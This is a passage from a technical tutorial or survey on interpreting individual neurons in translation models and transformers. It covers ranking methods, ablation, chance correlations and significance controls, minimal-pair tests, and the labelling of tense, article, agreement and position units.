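After finding the best pair, the method finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on, producing a ranked list of directions. A researcher can colour text by a direction, but the colours no longer show the activation of a single unit.

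These methods pick noticeably different units. For one English–Spanish model, Bau and colleagues list the top ten units from each ranking and give the share of each unit's variance that a word's position or identity explains. The table shows how many of each ten have more than half their variance explained this way.

| Ranking | Explained by position | Explained by word identity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
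| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MinCorr | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| LinReg | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Bau and colleagues conclude that MaxCorr and especially MinCorr tend to find position units, while LinReg and SVCCA tend to find information about the current word. Their explanation is that a few units can represent position, while a word's identity takes many. The number of position units in each method's top ten supports the conclusion for MinCorr, but MaxCorr has no more of them than LinReg. MaxCorr's list is the most varied, and seems to include the model's best unit for marking noun phrases, which MinCorr ranks around 54th. Someone who highlighted only MinCorr's top ten might well overestimate how much of a translation encoder is devoted to position.

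Gurnee and colleagues applied the idea to transformers. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, using activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other models for the neuron with the most correlated activations. This search should find some correlation even if individual neurons don't correspond, because the models were trained on the same text and the search picks the best match from thousands of neurons. They therefore repeated it after mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models with a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation with a real neuron minus its highest correlation with a mixed one, averaged over the other models.

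Only 1,253 of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. These neurons were usually inactive, with occasional large activations, so their highlighted text tends to be clean. They are therefore a poor guide to typical neurons.

The share of neurons that count as "universal" depends heavily on the cut-off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measured this share in five copies of GPT-2 small at several points in training. At the last point, 11.3% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. Most neurons that passed at one point also passed at the next, so the ranking isn't specific to one stage of training.

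### Erasing the top units

Bau and colleagues tested their rankings by erasing units, because agreement between models doesn't prove that a unit matters. They ran the encoder as usual, set the chosen units to zero at every word, and ran the decoder on the remaining activations. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

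In an English–Spanish model, erasing the 10% of units (50) ranked highest by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg reduced BLEU by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the lowest-ranked 10% reduced it by only 2 to 3 points. With SVCCA, removing five directions reduced BLEU by 15 points, but each direction can combine all 500 units, so this isn't comparable to erasing five units.

Dalvi and colleagues got a similar result with their cross-model ranking of about 2,000 units. Erasing the top 50 units (2.5% of the total) lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Erasing units in the order of their rankings for parts of speech and for semantic tags did less damage than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. So the best units for predicting nouns and verbs are not necessarily the ones that the translation depends on most, although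 both methods ranked the same position units near the top.

These results are good evidence for the rankings as a whole, but weak evidence about any one unit. A loss of 15 to 20 points, shared equally among 50 units, is only 0.3 to 0.4 points per unit. A few units may account for most of the loss, or translation quality may drop only when many units are removed at once.

Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing the universal neurons in the transformer GPT-2 small changed its predictions far more than zeroing all the other neurons. Taken literally, this means that about 95% of the MLP neurons could be zeroed with minimal effect, which is hard to believe and needs an independent check. The effect of zeroing universal neurons was also much larger in the first layer than in the others, so the result may reflect a small group of early neurons more than universal neurons in general.

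### Ranking units by their effect on an output

A researcher can also erase each unit in turn and rank the units by the effect, rather than ranking them first and erasing them afterwards. Sajjad and colleagues describe one version that looks for units whose removal lowers the model's overall performance, and another that looks for units whose removal changes a particular prediction. Attribution methods, such as the one Arora and colleagues used to find verb-agreement neurons, estimate these effects without a separate run for every unit.

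Erasing units one at a time can miss units that do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in this field, gives an example. Two units, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Erasing either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. Both units therefore get a score of zero, even though erasing them together would make the output always 0.

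Testing groups of units would solve this, but the number of groups grows very quickly with group size. With 2,000 units there are about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three. Even a good ranking of this kind doesn't show what the top units respond to, so the researcher still has to colour some text and read it.

### How a search produces matches by chance

All of these methods rank some unit first, even when no unit is related to the property being studied. Suppose a model has 2,000 units that have nothing to do with verb tense, and a researcher correlates each one with a tense label on 20 tokens. A single unit's correlation will typically be about 0.16 in absolute value. But the researcher will highlight the unit with the strongest correlation, which will typically be about 0.7.

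If a unit and a label are unrelated, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of their correlation on n tokens is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3). Among 2,000 independent units, the largest absolute value has an even chance of exceeding about 3.58 standard deviations. With 20 tokens, this is 3.58/√17 = 0.87, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.70. The largest correlation is typically about 0.35 with 100 tokens and about 0.08 with 2,000.

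Adding text helps much more than adding units hurts. Even for a model with 450,000 units, the typical best correlation is only about 0.11 on 2,000 tokens, compared with over 0.8 on 20 tokens.

The problem is even easier to see with a highlighted sentence of 20 words, one of which is the name of a month. If a unit's activations are unrelated to the words, it has a one in 20 chance of being most active on the month. So about 100 of the 2,000 units would peak there by chance, and any of them would look like a month unit in a figure. Only about five would also peak on the month in a second sentence of the same length, and probably none would in a third.

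Real units are not independent. If many of them are nearly copies of each other, the search has effectively fewer chances to find a lucky match. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent either, but this makes lucky matches more likely. A unit that stays on throughout a 230-character quotation gives 230 activations, but for testing a label these are closer to one observation. Counting every token separately can therefore make a match look much more convincing than it is.

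Researchers search through labels as well as units. Someone who compares 2,000 units with 50 possible labels has made 100,000 comparisons, even if the figure shows only one unit and one label. Someone who looks at an interesting unit and tries out labels in their head until one fits has also made more comparisons than the figure shows, but hasn't counted them.

### Checking the result of a search

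*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions because it tested a huge number of points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper deliberately omits the correction too, in a test on a copy of BERT whose weights are all random. It correlates activations on 300 film reviews with whether each review is positive, and some of the correlations pass the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05. At that threshold, testing 2,000 unrelated units would produce about 100 false positives.

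The strictest common correction, known as Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.000025 for 2,000 units. Shuffling the labels is a more flexible check. The researcher reassigns the labels to the words at random, repeats the whole search, and records the best score. After doing this B times, the researcher calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a best score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

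If the real score is higher than the scores from all 100 shuffles, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p is about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researcher has to repeat the whole search after each shuffle of the labels. If only the winning unit is tested against the shuffled labels, its score as the best of 2,000 units is compared with the typical score of a single unit. In the example with 20 tokens, this means comparing 0.7 with about 0.16, so a unit that won by chance would easily pass. When labels come in long runs, such as "inside a quotation", it is better to move whole stretches of them together, because shuffling word by word breaks up the runs and makes chance matches look rarer than they are.

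Antverg and Belinkov used random labels to test the classifier that ranks the units, whereas shuffling tests whether the search found more than chance would. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a classifier could learn the labels only by memorising words. The classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If selectivity is low, a good score on the real labels may reflect memorised words more than grammar.

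Neither control shows whether the model learned the property in training. Each word enters a network as its own vector, so even a unit with random weights can be reliably more active on some words than on others. If those words happen to be mostly nouns, the unit's activation will correlate with nouns, and a comparison with shuffled labels will confirm the correlation.

To deal with this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT with 100 copies that have random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did clearly better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers. These probes use whole layers, but the same comparison works for single units. The researcher runs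 the search on the random copies and checks whether their best units score as well as the trained model's.

A researcher who wants a long list of units rather than the single best one may accept a few mistakes in the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this approach to sparse autoencoder features with a method called model-X knockoffs. The method makes a fake version of each feature that relates to the other features as the original does but adds no information about the label. It then keeps only the features that score higher than their fakes by a large enough margin. The paper describes the result as at most 10% false positives among 129 discoveries. However, the method limits the average share of false positives over many repetitions, so any one list of 129 could contain more than 13.

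The easiest check is to choose the unit on one set of sentences and make the figure from another. If the match was luck, the correlation of 0.7 on the first 20 tokens will typically drop to around 0.16 on the next 20. The check fails if the researcher tries several new passages and prints the best one, because that is another search for a good match.

The figure's caption should also say how many units and labels the researcher searched, and on how much text. These numbers can make a result more convincing, because a reader can't tell from one highlighted sentence how likely the result is to be luck. Dalvi and colleagues, for example, ranked their units on 20,000 sentences. If these averaged 25 words, the best chance correlation among 2,000 unrelated units would be only about 0.005, so their top units for common labels are very unlikely to be due to luck.

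## Reading verb-tense, article and phrase units

A unit can get the wrong label even when its match with a property isn't due to chance, because properties of words tend to occur together. For example, English past-tense verbs mostly end in "-ed", and German articles mostly stand at the start of a noun phrase. A unit that responds to one property will also look like a unit for the properties that accompany it. Highlighted text can distinguish between them only if it contains words that have one property without the other, such as a past-tense verb that doesn't end in "-ed".

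### The verb unit and the article unit

Dalvi and colleagues label unit 1902 of their translation model an English verb unit. In their example, which begins "Supports the efforts of the Libyan authorities to recover funds misappropriated", the unit has a high positive activation on "Supports" and a high negative one on "misappropriated". They conclude that it responds positively to third person singular present-tense verbs and negatively to past-tense verbs.

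The same picture fits several other labels. "Supports" is also capitalised, ends in "-s" and is the first word printed. "Misappropriated" ends in "-ed" and is strictly a participle here, not a past-tense verb. Participles have no tense of their own, so "funds misappropriated next year" can refer to the future.

The rest of the sentence gives weak evidence that the "-s" ending doesn't fully explain the neuron's response. "Efforts", "authorities" and "funds" also end in "-s", but Dalvi and colleagues mention no response to them. Their model also uses word embeddings. If it looks up one learned vector for each whole word, it has no direct access to spelling, although it can still learn that words ending in "-ed" occur in similar contexts.

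It is harder to rule out that the unit responds to the capital letter. Bau and colleagues print what appears to be the same sentence with a paragraph number in front of it, so "Supports" probably didn't open the sentence that the model read. But many paragraphs in United Nations resolutions begin with a number and a capitalised third-person singular verb, such as "Recognizes", "Reiterates" or "Supports". The grammatical form and the capital letter often occur together there, so more examples from resolutions would not separate them. Another sentence in the same test data opens with "Spreads between sovereign bonds". "Spreads" is a capitalised noun ending in "-s", so the unit's activation on it would be more informative than its activation on another ten resolutions.

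Dalvi and colleagues' article unit, number 590, comes from a German-to-English translation model. In the example, a speaker mentions having placed an ad on eBay a few weeks earlier: "vor ein paar Wochen eine Anzeige bei Ebay". The unit is active around "ein" and "eine". "Eine" is an ordinary indefinite article, but "ein paar" is a fixed expression meaning "a few", and its "ein" doesn't take the case ending an article would need here. Because the sentence has only one ordinary article and no definite article (der, die or das), it can't show whether the unit responds to articles in general or only to indefinite ones.

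The colour also appears to continue past each article, from "ein" to "paar" and from "eine" to the noun "Anzeige". This would fit a unit that responds to whole indefinite phrases or to quantities, or one that responds to the article and then decays slowly, as an LSTM cell can. The word "einige" ("some") at the start of the sentence is a useful control because it also begins with "ein" but appears uncoloured.

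A unit may plausibly respond to indefinite articles alone. In an English–Spanish model, Bau and colleagues found one unit whose typical words are "one", "a", "an" and an opening bracket, and others that respond to words such as "the", "this" and "that". Their comments also show how loose such labels can be. Unit 228 appears in two of their tables with the same five items, "'s", "the", "this", "on" and "that", but the comment is "Unknown" in one table and "Possibly determiners" in the other. Determiners are words like "the", "this" or "my" that introduce a noun. The possessive "'s" fits that label better than it may seem, since "Libya's funds" leaves no room for a "the" before "funds", but "on" doesn't fit.

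### A tense unit that is sometimes wrong

Bau and colleagues measured how well single units in an English–Arabic model predict verb tense, using spaCy, an automatic tagger, to mark the tense of each verb in the test data. One tense unit has an F1 score of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. In the first five test sentences, its activation is positive on "recognizes", "recalls" and "commemorate", and negative on "published", "disbursed" and "held".

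"Held" is the most informative of these words because it is irregular. This model builds the vector for each word from its characters, so a unit could easily learn to respond to "-ed". Bau and colleagues take the response to "held" as a sign that the unit uses context as well as spelling. That is plausible, but "held" is a common word, and the model could instead have learned that these four letters mark the past tense.

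The unit also gives weak false positives on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in "-s", as verbs like "recognizes" do. Spelling therefore seems to explain part of the response. A figure without these two nouns would have looked more convincing but been less informative.

The label "past forms, including participles, against other verb forms" would fit all six words in the test sentences at least as well as "past against present". "Commemorate" occurs in the phrase "to commemorate the tenth anniversary", so it is an infinitive and not in the present tense. Of the three past examples, only "disbursed" is an ordinary past-tense verb. "Published" comes from "has published" and "held" from "meeting, held on 11 May 2015", so both are participles.

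Bau and colleagues then looked for the unit's closest match in each of their other models. The table gives the absolute value of each match's correlation with the unit. It covers three models for each language except Arabic, which has two because the unit comes from the third.

| Model translates English into | Correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.66, 0.57 | 0.62 |
| French | 0.69, 0.58, 0.48 | 0.58 |
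| Russian | 0.50, 0.39, 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Chinese | 0.51, 0.30, 0.18 | 0.33 |
| English (copying) | 0.33, 0.19, 0.03 | 0.18 |

In nine of the 15 translation models, the tense unit was the best single predictor of tense. Bau and colleagues conclude that tense emerges when a model translates but not when it copies, and that the lower values for Chinese may reflect its lack of explicit tense marking. The difference between copying and translating is fairly clear. The evidence about Chinese is weak, because its average is barely below Spanish's and its best match is slightly stronger than Russian's.

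Even the copying result is about single units rather than tense as such. A model that copies English has to distinguish "supports" from "supported" to produce the right word. But it can do this by representing which word it has read, without a separate unit that groups all past-tense verbs.

### Brackets, noun phrases, dates and list numbers

Some units give the same word different activations in different places. In Bau and colleagues' English–Spanish model, the identity of the current word explains 31% of the variance of the unit that marks brackets and 30% of the variance of the best noun-phrase unit. It explains between 83% and 96% for the three units that seem to respond to determiners, which give each word a nearly fixed activation. All these percentages are probably a little too high, because a word that occurs only once in the test data counts as perfectly explained.

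A bracket unit has to depend on context, since any word can occur inside brackets. In each of 15 translation models with the same architecture, Bau and colleagues looked for the unit that best predicted whether a token was inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. In 13 models, the best unit scored between 0.54 and 0.76, well above the second best. In the other two, the top two units scored almost the same, below 0.4, so not every model has a single bracket unit.

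The printed example, however, fits more than one label. The unit is positive on the words between the brackets in a passage that introduces "Hague Conference" as the short name of an organisation. The name is also in quotation marks, so a unit for quotations or for short names would be positive on the same two words. Testing the unit on one sentence with brackets but no quotation marks, and another with quotation marks but no brackets, would be enough to distinguish a bracket unit from a quotation unit.

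The noun-phrase unit is positive on the first word of a noun phrase and negative on the words that follow. It classifies words as beginning, inside or outside a noun phrase with about 79% accuracy, compared with 64% to 77% for the best units in the other 14 models. Many English noun phrases start with "the" or "a", so the unit might instead be detecting determiners. Bau and colleagues' example includes the phrase "Security Council resolution", which follows "under" and has no determiner. If the unit is positive on "Security" and negative on "Council" and "resolution", it is detecting the phrase rather than a determiner.

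Bau and colleagues' date units show how a word that happens to be in the examples can correct a label. In the two highlighted sentences, one unit in an English–Arabic model responds to "2015", but also to "7439th", the number of a meeting, and "10.15", a time of day, so the researchers call it an approximate year detector. "Four digits" might be an even better label. A second unit responds to "May" and "April". It could be labeled "month", but alternatives include "word between a day and a year", since the month is in that position in both sentences. A sentence like "The committee will meet again in May" would test this.

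The list-number figure is the best of these. It shows the first ten sentences of the test data, coloured by the activation of the unit for numbers that open a sentence. Some sentences open with ordinary words and others have numbers in the middle, so a reader can see that the unit activates strongly only when a number opens the sentence. The figure also counts against a less obvious label, "number before a full stop". The list numbers all come before a full stop, but so does "2015" at the end of the first sentence, which does not activate the unit strongly. The figure does not rule out "short number before a full stop", but a sentence ending in "paragraph 31." would test that label.

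### Sentences that differ in one respect

The list-number figure contained good controls because the test data happened to include them. It is more reliable to write them. The researcher takes two sentences that differ in one respect, which linguists call a minimal pair, runs both through the model, and subtracts one activation from the other:

d = zⱼ(sentence A) − zⱼ(sentence B)

Both activations are measured at the word of interest. Anything the two sentences share should affect both activations about equally, so a large d suggests an effect of what differs between the sentences.

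One change to the text usually changes several properties at once. Replacing "supports" with "supported", for example, changes both the tense and the ending. The researcher therefore needs more than one pair, chosen so that each rival label implies a different pattern of activations across the set. The table gives such a set for a unit like 1902. The researcher records the activation on the italicized word. A plus means strongly positive, a minus strongly negative and a zero neither.

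| Sentence | Tense | Verb form (participles count as past) | Ending in -s or -ed | First word of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She *supports* the plan. | + | + | + | 0 |
| She *supported* the plan. | − | − | − | 0 |
| They *held* meetings in May. | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Meetings *held* in May were short. | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
| These *cities* are old. | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| *Cities* like these are old. | 0 | 0 | + | + |
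| Every week they *cut* prices. | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Last week they *cut* prices. | − | − | 0 | 0 |

The last pair is the most demanding because "cut" has the same form in the present and the past, so any difference in the unit's activation on it must come from the context. A unit with a fixed value for each word would give "cut" the same colour in both sentences, however well it did on the first three sentences. The time expression comes before the verb, so the test is fair for a model that reads from left to right.

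Real units will rarely match one column exactly. Bau and colleagues' tense unit is negative on the participle "held", which fits the second column, and weakly positive on nouns in "-s", which fits the third. Reporting such a mixture is better than choosing the nearest column. If a unit activates at −0.8 on "supported" and −0.3 on "held", the "-ed" ending probably contributes to the response but can't account for all of it.

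The next set is for the German article unit. The competing explanations are that the unit responds to all articles, only to indefinite articles, to the first word of any phrase that contains a noun, to every word of a phrase that begins with an article, or to the words "ein", "eine", "der", "die" and "das" whatever their role in the sentence.

| Sentence | Article | Indefinite article | First word of phrase | Whole phrase with article | Listed words |
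|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ich sehe *eine* Anzeige. (I see an ad.) | + | + | + | + | + |
| Ich sehe *die* Anzeige. (I see the ad.) | + | 0 | + | + | + |
| Ich sehe *diese* Anzeige. (I see this ad.) | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Ich sehe *alte* Anzeigen. (I see old ads.) | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Ich sehe eine *alte* Anzeige. (I see an old ad.) | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Ich sehe nur *eine*. (I see only one.) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
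| Ich sehe Anzeigen, *die* alt sind. (I see ads that are old.) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |

The second sentence alone would show whether the unit responds to definite articles, which Dalvi and colleagues' example does not settle. The fifth tests whether the colour really continues past the article. In the last two sentences, "eine" and "die" are pronouns, so a unit that responds to them is matching the word rather than its grammatical role. The sixth sentence is a fair test only for a model that also uses the text after "eine", as Dalvi and colleagues' encoder does.

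A set like this needs many versions with different words, since each word has its own quirks. To study verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find neurons for each of four sentence patterns, and kept another 40 for testing. Each pair keeps the template fixed and varies whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "The parents" and "The parent". Choosing words that the model splits into the same number of tokens also helps, so that token positions don't change along with the grammar.

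### The current word or the next one

All the labels so far describe the highlighted word. In a language model, a unit may instead help predict the next word, so the colour falls one token before the word that matters. In "She ate the apple in the kitchen", a unit that detects articles colours "the" both times. A unit that helps predict an article colours "ate" and "in", which seem to have little in common unless the reader considers the next word. A unit that helps predict a noun is even more misleading, because it colours "the" both times, exactly as an article detector does. To separate these two, the researcher can try "She ate my apple", where a noun is just as likely to follow "my" but there is no article.

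With a larger text, the researcher can compare each activation with the label of the same token and with the label of the next one. If a unit's activations match "article" better on the next token, the unit probably helps predict articles. This comparison only makes sense for models that predict the next token. Dalvi and colleagues' translation encoder doesn't, but its units can still reflect what the model has to produce. Bau and colleagues found a unit in an English–Spanish encoder that is very positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures" and very negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects". The first three have feminine translations in Spanish and the others masculine ones, which a researcher couldn't tell from the English text alone.

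Weights offer a check that doesn't depend on the choice of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, searched models including GPT-2 Large for what they call next-token neurons. They compared each neuron's output vector w_out with the vector eₜ of every token t in the vocabulary and took the best match:

s = max over t of (w_out · eₜ)

A high score means that the neuron, when active, pushes the model towards one token. The best-matching neurons tend to be in the later layers. One of them predicts "go", and a prompt that activates it strongly ends "while baseball stadiums can come and". Highlighting would colour "and", so a reader could easily mistake the neuron for a conjunction unit. An earlier neuron of this kind predicts "an", so highlighting would mark the words before the article.

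Neo and colleagues also studied what activates these neurons and found that the same neuron can activate in several contexts. One attention head helps activate the neuron that predicts "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". A label based on the predicted word can therefore describe the neuron's output correctly but omit most of what activates it.

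The highlighting on an article can also depend on the surrounding text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 Small by holding the current token fixed at "the" and estimating how every other word in the text raises or lowers a neuron's input. For neuron 704, words such as "favour", "colour" and "BBC" raise it, while "favor", "color" and "center" lower it. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, so the same "the" can be highlighted differently in a British newspaper than in an American one. In a check on 1,000 web texts, the estimates had a median correlation of 0.95 with the actual effect of the surrounding text. The method covers only six attention heads in that layer, but a reader can easily apply the same idea by keeping the highlighted word fixed and changing the text around it.

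### Number and agreement in transformers

The clearest recent evidence on both detecting and predicting units concerns grammatical number. The verb that follows "The secretaries near the cars" must agree with "secretaries", although "cars" is closer. A unit that detects plural nouns and a unit that predicts a plural verb would both be active on "cars". Only the predicting unit should be active on the last word of "The secretaries near the car", and only the detecting unit on the last word of "The secretary near the cars".

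Arora and colleagues examined 500 neurons that affect the verb in sentences of this type. At the subject and the preposition after it, they found mostly middle-layer neurons that represent the noun's grammatical number. At the last word before the verb, they found neurons from very late layers that represent the number of the coming verb. Attention can carry information from the noun to the words after it, so a neuron for plural subjects may well activate even on a preposition such as "near", which has no plural.

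Arora and colleagues describe a few of these neurons individually. One in layer 29 is active just before forms of "be" in several languages, including the "'m" of "I'm", so in English some of its highlighting would fall on "I". Another, in layer 30, is active at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino". They label it by the phrase, but a plural verb often comes next, so "prepares a plural verb" is also a reasonable label. The sentence "I met Chen and Sandino" would help distinguish the two, because it contains the same phrase but a plural verb is no longer likely to follow.

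A third neuron, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns across languages, according to Arora and colleagues. Their examples are "ADCs", "EVs" and the Russian "sinimi", a plural form of the word for "deep blue". But "sinimi" is an adjective, so "plural" may be a better label than "plural noun". The automatic label for the neuron's positive activations is "words indicating qualities or categories", with no reference to plurals or nouns. Two readings of the same neuron can therefore differ widely, even when both start from its strongest examples.

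*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction in the much smaller Pythia-70M, using features from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons. It separates features for "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. The corresponding singular features were less effective. The paper suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, and it reports similar results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

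If they are right, a researcher who looks for a singular unit may not find a good one, even in a model that handles singular nouns well. An uncoloured noun could simply be singular. Unit 1902 seems to work differently, since it has a distinct, strong activation for each of its two verb types. The Pythia model also has some features that mark plural nouns but don't affect the verb, so a feature can be labelled accurately and still play no part in agreement.

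Number units may also respond to more than the kind of agreement used to find them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that large language models share units between different kinds of agreement. A neuron found with sentences like "The parents are" might then also respond to the match between "these" and "books", in which case the label "plural verb" would be too narrow.

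The recent evidence on verbs and tense is less detailed. Arora and colleagues mention tense among the properties in the neurons' labels, but the neurons they describe individually mostly concern number. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selected "key" neurons for parts of speech in Llama 3. Switching off the key neurons for verbs changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. Because these results are for groups of neurons, they support the existence of verb-related neurons in a modern transformer but don't show that any single neuron deserves the label "verb".

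## Reading word-position units

Position in the sentence is the easiest property to check a unit against, because a researcher can label every token correctly by counting. Testing a label like "past tense" requires text in which a person or a program has marked the tense of every verb, and both make mistakes. Position is also easy to change while the words stay the same. For example, putting "Yesterday," in front of a sentence moves every other word along by two tokens.

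Position overlaps with other properties, though. In English, the first word has a capital letter, the last token is usually a full stop, and subjects mostly come before verbs. A unit that detects full stops would be highly active at the end of nearly every sentence. A simple control is to shuffle the words, which won't change the sequence of colours if the unit depends only on position.

### What unit 1903 could be counting

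Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a word is at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence, and unit 1903 was first in the resulting ranking. This is the unit whose activation rises from negative to positive over the Security Council sentence.

At least three quantities would produce this gradient. For token i in a sentence of n tokens, they are the word index, i; the number of words remaining, n − i; and the fraction of the sentence read, (i − 1)/(n − 1), which goes from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last. Within one sentence n is constant, so each quantity is a linear function of the others, and no analysis of that sentence alone can distinguish them.

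Sentences of different lengths can distinguish between the explanations. The Security Council sentence has 31 tokens, counting punctuation. Suppose the activation rises in equal steps of 0.06, from −0.9 on the first token to 0.9 on the last. The table gives the activations that each explanation implies for a sentence of 11 tokens.

| What the unit tracks | First token | Sixth token | Last token |
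|---|---|---|---|
| Word index | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Fraction of the sentence read | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Words remaining | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Printing a short sentence under the long one in the original figure would probably have shown which quantity the unit tracks. In the figure's colours, the short sentence would be red throughout for a unit that tracks word index and blue throughout for one that tracks words remaining. It would go through the full range from red to blue only for a unit that tracks the fraction of the sentence completed.

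The method Dalvi and colleagues used to find the unit gives some support to the idea that it tracks position as a fraction of the sentence. If "beginning", "middle" and "end" are thirds of each sentence, a unit that tracks word index would predict them badly, because the tenth word is near the end of a short sentence and near the beginning of a long one. But these labels are so coarse that a unit that jumped between three levels could work as well for the classifier as one that rises smoothly. The unit's number may instead suggest that it counts the words remaining. If the numbering goes layer by layer, with the forward direction first, unit 1903 is in the part of the second layer that reads from the last word to the first, where a unit would most naturally count the words remaining.

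Belinkov and Glass also use a position unit as the example of a heatmap in their survey, and remark that the colours let a user quickly grasp what the unit does. This is truer of position than of most properties, because the reader can see where each word falls on the page. In a list of top-activating words, a unit that peaks at the end of sentences could easily look like a full-stop detector. The colours still need a legend, because Belinkov and Glass use blue for negative values and red for positive ones, while Dalvi and colleagues do the reverse. The same unit would therefore appear in opposite colours in the two figures.

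### Explained variance

Bau and colleagues put a number on how closely a unit follows position, using explained variance. The researcher groups the tokens of a test text by position, averages the unit's activation at each position, and divides the variance of these averages by the total variance of the activations:

explained variance = Σₚ nₚ(mₚ − m)² / Σₜ(zₜ − m)²

Here zₜ is the activation on token t, m is the average activation over all tokens, mₚ is the average at position p, and nₚ is the number of tokens at that position. The result is 100% if all tokens at the same position have the same activation, and 0% if every position has the same average.

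Suppose a unit has the activations (−0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9) on one four-word sentence and (−0.7, −0.3, 0.1, 0.9) on another. The averages at the four positions are −0.8, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, and the overall average is 0. The variance of the position averages is (0.64 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.81)/4 = 0.395. The total variance, over all eight activations, is 3.2/8 = 0.4. Position therefore explains 0.395/0.4 = 98.75% of the variance.

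With only the first sentence, each position has a single activation, which is also its average. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, so the explained variance is 100% for any unit whose activation varies at all, including one that responds to nouns. A single highlighted sentence therefore can't show how much of a unit's variance is explained by position.

Adding a second sentence only partly solves the problem. If a unit's activation is unrelated to how N tokens are divided into K groups, the grouping will still explain (K − 1)/(N − 1) of its variance on average. With eight tokens and four positions, this is 3/7, or 43%. With 100,000 tokens and 100 positions, it is about 0.1%, so a large test set practically removes the problem for position. The problem is larger for word identity because there are far more words than positions. If the 100,000 tokens contain 8,000 different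 words, an unrelated unit will average about 8%.

A high score for one kind of position doesn't rule out the others. Suppose a unit tracks the fraction of the sentence, with activations of −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 on a four-token sentence and −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on a seven-token one. Grouping the tokens by word index explains 85% of the variance, and so does grouping them by words remaining. Someone who tried only the word index would probably have accepted that result. Grouping by fraction explains 100%, and the comparison is fair because all three groupings have seven groups. Calculating all three takes very little computation.

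### Position and word identity in a translation encoder

Bau and colleagues calculated explained variance over their whole test set for the top-ranked units of an English–Spanish model. Position explains more than half the variance of eight units in the top tens of their three single-unit rankings. The table lists these eight, then three units that mostly track word identity.

| Unit | Explained by position | Explained by word identity |
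|---|---|---|
| 464 | 92% | 10% |
| 342 | 88% | 7.9% |
| 124 | 77% | 48% |
| 480 | 70% | 12% |
| 383 | 67% | 6.5% |
| 485 | 64% | 10% |
| 250 | 63% | 6.8% |
| 154 | 63% | 15% |
| 494 | 3.5% | 96% |
| 228 | 0.38% | 96% |
| 260 | 0.71% | 94% |

Unit 464 is a very clear position unit. Its 10% for word identity may mean very little, since several other position units score between 6% and 12%, roughly what chance could produce in a test set with a large vocabulary. The two percentages can add up to more than 100% because position and word identity overlap. The overlap is largest for unit 124, at 77% and 48%. A unit that mainly marked the first word of a sentence could have similar scores, because some words, such as a capitalised "The", occur mostly at the start.

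Bau and colleagues argue that position needs few units because it is a simple property, while a word carries several kinds of linguistic information. To translate "resolutions", for example, the decoder needs the word's meaning, its part of speech and the fact that it is plural, and different units can hold each of these. Position is a single number, which an LSTM can store in one unit by adding a small amount at every word.

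This explains why there are few position units but not why there are eight. They could be near copies of each other, or some could count from the start of the sentence and others from the end. Precision could be another reason. An LSTM unit's output has to stay between −1 and 1, so a unit that rises or falls steadily across a 100-word sentence changes by at most about 0.02 per word, and other influences on the unit could easily hide a change that small. Several units that each change quickly over a different part of the sentence would give a more precise position. The percentages can't distinguish these possibilities, but a plot of each unit's average activation against position would.

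### Units that control the length of a translation

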